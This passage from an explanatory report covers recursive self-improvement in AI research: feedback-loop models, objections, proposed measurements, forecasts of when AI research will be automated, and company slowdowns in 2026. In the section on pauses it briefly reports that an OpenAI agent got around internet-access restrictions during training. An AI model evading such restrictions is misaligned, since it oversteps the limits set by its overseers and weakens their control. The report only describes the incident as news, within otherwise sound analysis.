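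Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this test the switch from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive. The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that uplift comes to 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

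They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. An average over 16 points can understate the current feedback, since an extra point probably helped research much less in early 2025 than it does now. A twelvefold uplift over the same 16 points would just about reach the threshold. Anthropic's staff also gave a figure of twelve in the informal polls described earlier, but for a later model, which presumably leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by more than 16 points. They were also estimating their own productivity, while the threshold applies to the whole research effort, including compute. The polls are a reason to repeat the calculation with better data, but they don't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

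Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar condition by treating improvements like infections. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. The corresponding number for AI research, with one symbol changed, is

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{h}.$$

The gain $a$ is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, training and deployment. The hardness $h$ is how much more difficult the improvement makes further progress. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement could make research 3 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain survives and further progress becomes 2 per cent harder. Then $R = 0.5 \times 3/2 = 0.75$, and the effects of the improvement die out.

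In this model, hiring more people or buying more compute can make progress much faster without changing $R$, so fast progress doesn't prove that research is amplifying itself. Slow progress doesn't rule out self-amplification either, because when $R$ is only slightly above 1, the effect is initially hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration. The doubling in pace that METR measured is compatible with self-amplification or its absence.

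### Several loops at once

Better AI can also help design chips, and it earns money that pays for more of them. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study how such effects combine in working paper 35155 of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (2026). They put the strength of each link in a table and calculate a single number from it, the dominant eigenvalue. Growth feeds on itself if this number exceeds 1.

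Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the rate of new software improvements by 0.8 per cent and of new hardware improvements by 0.3 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in hardware raises the rate of new hardware improvements by 0.8 per cent and of new software improvements by 0.3 per cent. Either loop would fade on its own, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both software and hardware improve by 1 per cent, new improvements in each arrive 1.1 per cent faster. The two together accelerate because this combined effect, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the four effects, is greater than 1.

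Chan and colleagues report the working paper's finding that automating both hardware and software research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks are hard to automate. This might not happen soon, because new chips and data centres take years to design and build, and local opposition can delay them further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

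Burtsev applies the same mathematics to competing laboratories. Each may have an $R$ below 1, but if they quickly adopt each other's improvements, the group can have an $R$ above 1. Measurements at a single company could therefore miss a feedback loop across the industry.

### How long each round takes

Good's argument includes no estimate of how long a machine needs to build its successor. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a case in which this time shrinks. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

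Ord shows that this result depends on the rounds getting shorter. If every round takes at least a week, at most 52 rounds fit into a year, so no finite gain per round can take capability to infinity within that year. The earlier equations don't show this because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a training run can take three months or more.

Companies can shorten the wait in two ways. They can keep improving an existing model through post-training and better tools, or they can use more efficient training to reach the same capability sooner rather than a higher capability in the same time. If training efficiency doubles, a three-month run takes six weeks. Shorter runs give up some capability in each generation. Ord also expects every kind of round to have some minimum length.

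A minimum length for development cycles rules out infinite growth but not very fast growth. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of $R$ per cycle, however much research happens during it. With $R = 1.5$, growth is at most 2.25-fold a year if a cycle takes six months and 130-fold if it takes one month.

Ord therefore thinks progress might speed up while automation shortens the rounds, continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Retraining time is a good objection to literally infinite progress, but a weak one to the explosion that Chan and colleagues have in mind, which only requires years of progress to fit into months.

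### Whether the ideas run out

The standard model already accounts for the objection that ideas get harder to find, using the parameter $\beta$. An estimate of $r$ above 1 means that in the past, extra research effort more than made up for the added difficulty. The model leaves out the possibility that the difficulty might suddenly increase as the good ideas run out.

An explosion uses up a lot of ideas. With $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 1.2$, progress becomes ten times as fast only after efficiency has doubled about 20 times, a millionfold gain. Some components can't improve nearly that much. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a "growth spurt", in which AI rapidly improves the parts it is good at and the other parts then limit the pace of progress.

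They also cite a METR experiment from July 2026 on speeding up NanoGPT, the small training program described earlier. An agent found its first improvements cheaply but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agent's result comes from a single run, and newer models have since done much better on OpenAI's version of this task. Still, one would expect this pattern if agents quickly exhaust the easy improvements and then get stuck.

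Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* bases the pessimistic case on a rough rule that raising reliability from 90 to 99 per cent takes ten times the compute, and reaching 99.9 takes ten times more again. For the optimistic case, it cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a laboratory's software becomes about four times as efficient every year. If both figures hold, each additional "nine" of reliability takes about 20 months on fixed hardware. If research went ten times as fast, each would take two months, until the efficiency gains ran out.

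Burtsev shows that even a brief period of self-amplification can have lasting effects. In one of his scenarios, $R$ starts at 0.75 and rises as AI-made improvements pass more easily into the next system. It peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 before the system is a third of the way to the limit of what current methods can achieve. Yet the system gets halfway to that limit in 13 years instead of 24. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as a forecast. A fundamentally new method could move the limit and start another such period.

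### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, rejected the idea in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that what people can do depends on their bodies, surroundings and tools, and above all on the knowledge that civilisation has accumulated, so intelligence cannot be increased by changing the brain alone. He also argued that science already improves itself by producing better instruments and methods, but he judged its progress to be roughly linear even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially.

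Chollet's point about surroundings is a strong argument against the idea that a lone machine could think its way to superintelligence. It is weaker against today's proposals, in which AI systems work inside companies with chips, data, records of past experiments and human colleagues. Burtsev explicitly treats self-improvement as a property of that larger system.

The comparison with science has two weaknesses. First, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Second, scientific discoveries don't directly produce more scientists. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, efficiency gains even at the current pace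 would expand the AI workforce that much in months or years.

These replies leave part of Chollet's objection unanswered. AI could get much better at AI research, where programs can check many of the results, without getting equally good at tasks that depend on experience of the world. In a later paper, which Ord cites, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would let current methods succeed in fields where no program can judge the results. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills, so Chollet's objection seems to be a stronger reason to think that an explosion would produce limited abilities than to think that one won't happen.

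### An experiment that could help

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. Suppose some teams get 16 times the labour, in the form of AI agents, and the same compute. If labour and compute have equal weights, these teams should make 1.9 times the progress with an elasticity of 0.5, four times with an elasticity of 1, and more than six times with an elasticity of 2. Other teams would get 16 times the compute and the same labour, to check the weights.

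The company should then repeat the test with larger experiments. If extra labour helps a lot with small networks but hardly at all with large ones, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version is probably closer to the truth. These tests would be expensive, even with AI agents in place of people. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both, though the productivity surveys so far give reason to treat their answers with caution.

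Measuring the feedback requires testing several generations of agents. Each generation would get the same hardware and budget to improve both a fixed, older training program and the company's current one. Gains on the older program would show how much better the agents have become at research. If those gains grow from one generation to the next while gains on the current program shrink, ideas are getting harder to find faster than the agents are improving. If both grow, the agents are improving faster than ideas are getting harder to find, at least for now. Ord warns that no measurement over a limited range can show whether growth will continue, so the company would have to repeat the test with every new generation and record how long each one took to build.

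## Forecasts of when AI research will be automated

Nobody has measured the feedback well enough to calculate when AI research will be automated, so forecasters extend trends, build models or ask experts. Forecasts published in 2026 range from early 2027 to the middle of the century. Forecasters disagree about the pace of AI progress, and they are often predicting different events.

### What the dates refer to

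In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, says an automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

This threshold is lower than it sounds. Suppose a company's programmers and AI systems together finish 100 features a month, while the AI alone would finish 50 and the programmers alone 40. The company has an automated coder by this definition, but laying off the programmers would halve its output.

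*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Roughly, an AI qualifies if a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The next milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

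OpenAI defines its milestones as jobs. It announced an automated research intern in September, and its next target is an automated researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted by The Indian Express. It is unclear from this wording how much progress the researcher must make or how much human help is allowed.

Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires AI to develop its successors with no human contribution. People often drop the word "full", which causes confusion. In October, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI ...", according to The Random Archivist's *2027*. He was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which could continue for years before the researchers become unnecessary.

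A seemingly modest change of definition can move a date by years. Suppose time horizons double every four months. One forecaster calls AI research automated when agents succeed at half of the tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Another requires success at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a year, or about 2,000 hours. Those tasks are 12 times as long, and the higher success rate adds a factor of about 5.5 if the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons is typical. Together,

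$$12 \times 5.5 = 66 \approx 2^6.$$

The second forecaster's date is therefore six doublings, or two years, later than the first's, even if they agree on how fast AI is improving.

### Extending a trend

The AI Futures Project's model originally extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons until they reached the length an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizons will double faster over time, an assumption that can change the forecast date a great deal.

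The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Using company data, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives him a horizon of nearly nine hours, 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

A horizon of nine hours has to double just over four times to reach a month of work, which takes about a year and a half at four months per doubling. A horizon of 16 minutes has to double more than nine times, which takes about three years at the same rate. If the horizon on real work doubles only once a year, it takes more than nine years. Naam finds a widening gap between benchmarks and real work, which is some evidence for the slower rates.

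In August, Lifland and his co-authors preferred to extrapolate the uplift that AI gives a company's software engineers. They estimate how long the uplift's excess over 1 takes to double. Suppose uplift rises from 1.5 to 2 in five months, which doubles the excess from 0.5 to 1. If the excess keeps doubling every five months, uplift will reach 3 after the next five months, then 5, 9 and 17 at five-month intervals. If an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 17, it will arrive 20 months after uplift reaches 2.

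Uplift figures often come from employees' estimates of their own productivity, which they may exaggerate. If people always report twice the true excess, the forecast is only one doubling too early, which is five months in this example. The error is larger if people exaggerate more as the tools improve.

Some of the newer trends cover very short periods. Anthropic's figures for the share of its AI research that Claude leads can be taken as 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. A straight line through them reaches 90 per cent in about December 2027. An S-shaped curve, often used to model the spread of a technology, reaches it in about February 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's data and concluded that near-full automation was plausible by the end of 2027.

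### The AI Futures Project's November update

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues said they all expected an SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

This was a large change. In the April update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. Their August forecasts were only slightly earlier. At that point, Kokotajlo gave an SAR a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median was about 2030, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Within three months, Lifland's date moved forward by about three years and Kokotajlo's by about one. Both had other reasons, but METR's study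 was the biggest single influence.

Lifland and colleagues interpret the study as showing that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November.

They used several methods to turn this into a date:

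| Method | SAR arrives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Automation adds no further acceleration |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Automation adds no further acceleration |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 | The later date trusts staff estimates of uplift |
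| Extend staff estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 | Uplift keeps growing exponentially |
| Tom Davidson's simplified feedback model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 | The 1.7 estimate is right |

Several of these methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. Davidson's model also assumes that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, but historical estimates of returns to research don't settle whether it is.

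The February date needs particular caution. The AI Futures Model includes the feedback from automation and produces many possible futures under different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures that matched METR's estimate. But a model that gave the observed result less than a 4 per cent chance may be wrong, and the few futures that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons.

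METR's estimate is also uncertain. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 4 per cent chance that AI is speeding progress up this much, and thinks METR's report is ten times as likely if it is as if it isn't. The chance should then rise to

$$\frac{0.04 \times 10}{0.04 \times 10 + 0.96} \approx 0.29.$$

This is a major change, but the outcome is still far from certain. A forecaster who before November already found the evidence from inside the companies convincing would start much higher. The estimate of AI's share is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

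Lifland and colleagues allow for some of this. Their forecast dates get later when they also require the model's runs to match a speedup of only 1.2 in May. They warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

In a simpler extrapolation, which Cotra herself calls naive, the acceleration keeps compounding and leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

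### Company targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but this date is a target, not a median forecast. When chief executive Sam Altman announced the goal in October 2025, he said the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). OpenAI has since said it is making strong progress.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a personal forecast for full recursive self-improvement. He gave a 30 per cent chance that a system able to train its own successor would appear in 2027 and thought it more likely to arrive by the end of 2028, according to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026). In October, before METR's study came out, he wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to "become possible in 2027", as quoted in NDTV's *AI Could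 Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). The quoted statement doesn't include a new percentage.

Clark based his forecast on recent mathematical results that looked creative and on rapid improvement in TasteVal scores. TasteVal supports only part of that forecast, because it doesn't test whether a system can choose a research problem or train its own successor.

### Asking experts

The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050. The median date among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, was 2047.

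These dates are more than 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's, even though the institute's definition of AGI is no stricter. The institute's AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. TED-AI has to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding, yet Lifland and colleagues think it could arrive before 2028. The panel answered before METR's study appeared, and some of its members may have changed their minds since. But a gap this large suggests that the two groups also disagree about how AI progress works.

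Survey answers can depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation (Wesney 2026, *Futures of Intelligence*). Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

Interviews can show why experts disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The questions covered how AI research might be automated, how companies would use the resulting systems, and what to do about the risks.

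Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over more of the research. They disagreed about how long this would take and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the current systems, but they may also be more inclined to believe in the work they have chosen. The interviews can't establish which of these explains the difference.

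Participants also disagreed about whether the public would see the most capable systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20 per cent expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy often argued that releasing a model would help competitors and use compute that the company needed for research. Others thought companies would have to release their models to earn revenue and satisfy investors. If the best models stay internal, outsiders might not learn that a company had passed one of these milestones until months later.

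Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share probably doesn't represent the whole field, because people who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found many of the participants through papers on self-improvement, relevant workshops or personal recommendations. Participants were split on whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a strong response, but nearly all supported more transparency.

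### How earlier forecasts fared

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one possible future in detail. They later clarified that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers still took the scenario as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by early 2026. They found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the first figure to about 75 per cent.

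In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029:

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months}, \qquad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51 \text{ months}.$$

At 75 per cent, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. These calculations assume a constant ratio, but the scenario itself depends on progress speeding up.

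By the end of 2025, the group had moved its forecast for full coding automation about three to five years later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made this change largely because it predicted a smaller speedup of research from AI before that point than the earlier model had. METR's study now suggests that the speedup has been larger than the revised model predicted. The group therefore probably lowered its estimate of the speedup too far, and raising that estimate has now moved its forecasts earlier again.

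Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also became more cautious in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trend. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

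He also underestimated how well agents would handle large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on such tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks; he had expected about four times. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra writes that her software engineering forecasts of 14 January 2026 looked "much too conservative" to her within weeks.

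Some optimistic forecasts also look wrong. Anthropic predicted that what it calls "powerful AI", a system more capable than leading experts in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged this unlikely. That doubt seems justified so far, since people still direct Anthropic's research with only weeks left before 2027.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress, and have sometimes overcorrected. Many of the underestimates concerned checkable work such as programming, while Naam's data suggest that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. A forecast of automated AI research has to cover both checkable work and real research tasks.

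### If companies slow down on purpose

A deliberate slowdown can take two forms, and they affect the date differently. Let $D$ be the number of months a milestone would take at the old pace of progress, $v$ the current pace as a multiple of the old one, and $P$ the length of a complete pause in months. The time until the milestone is

$$\frac{D}{v} + P.$$

If $D = 24$ and $v = 2$, the milestone is 12 months away. A three-month pause would delay it to 15 months, and an agreement to return to the old pace would delay it to 24. A short pause therefore delays the milestone much less than a lasting limit on speed.

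The pauses in 2026 were short or partial. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers a period that includes this pause.

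In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause of training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay to its products was probably a few months at most. In October, OpenAI said it would no longer train its models on the live internet, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), and that restriction may last longer.

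In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Trump's opposition matters because companies may not keep to a voluntary limit if they suspect their competitors of breaking it.

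Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December, Amodei had published a second essay setting out five elements he thinks AI legislation needs. OpenAI had also begun to allow some form of embedded evaluators.

Limiting the pace also requires a way to measure it. In November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its pretrained models over time and proposed it as a pacing measure. Perplexity describes how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens. The measure is hard to distort with benchmark-specific training, but it covers only pretraining, so a company could keep perplexity constant while improving its agents through post-training and better tools.

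Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and if their forecast helps bring that about, their dates will turn out too early. Even the possibility of a slowdown lowers the chance that an SAR will arrive by a given date. For example, if an SAR has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2027, the overall chance of an SAR in 2027 is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 per cent.
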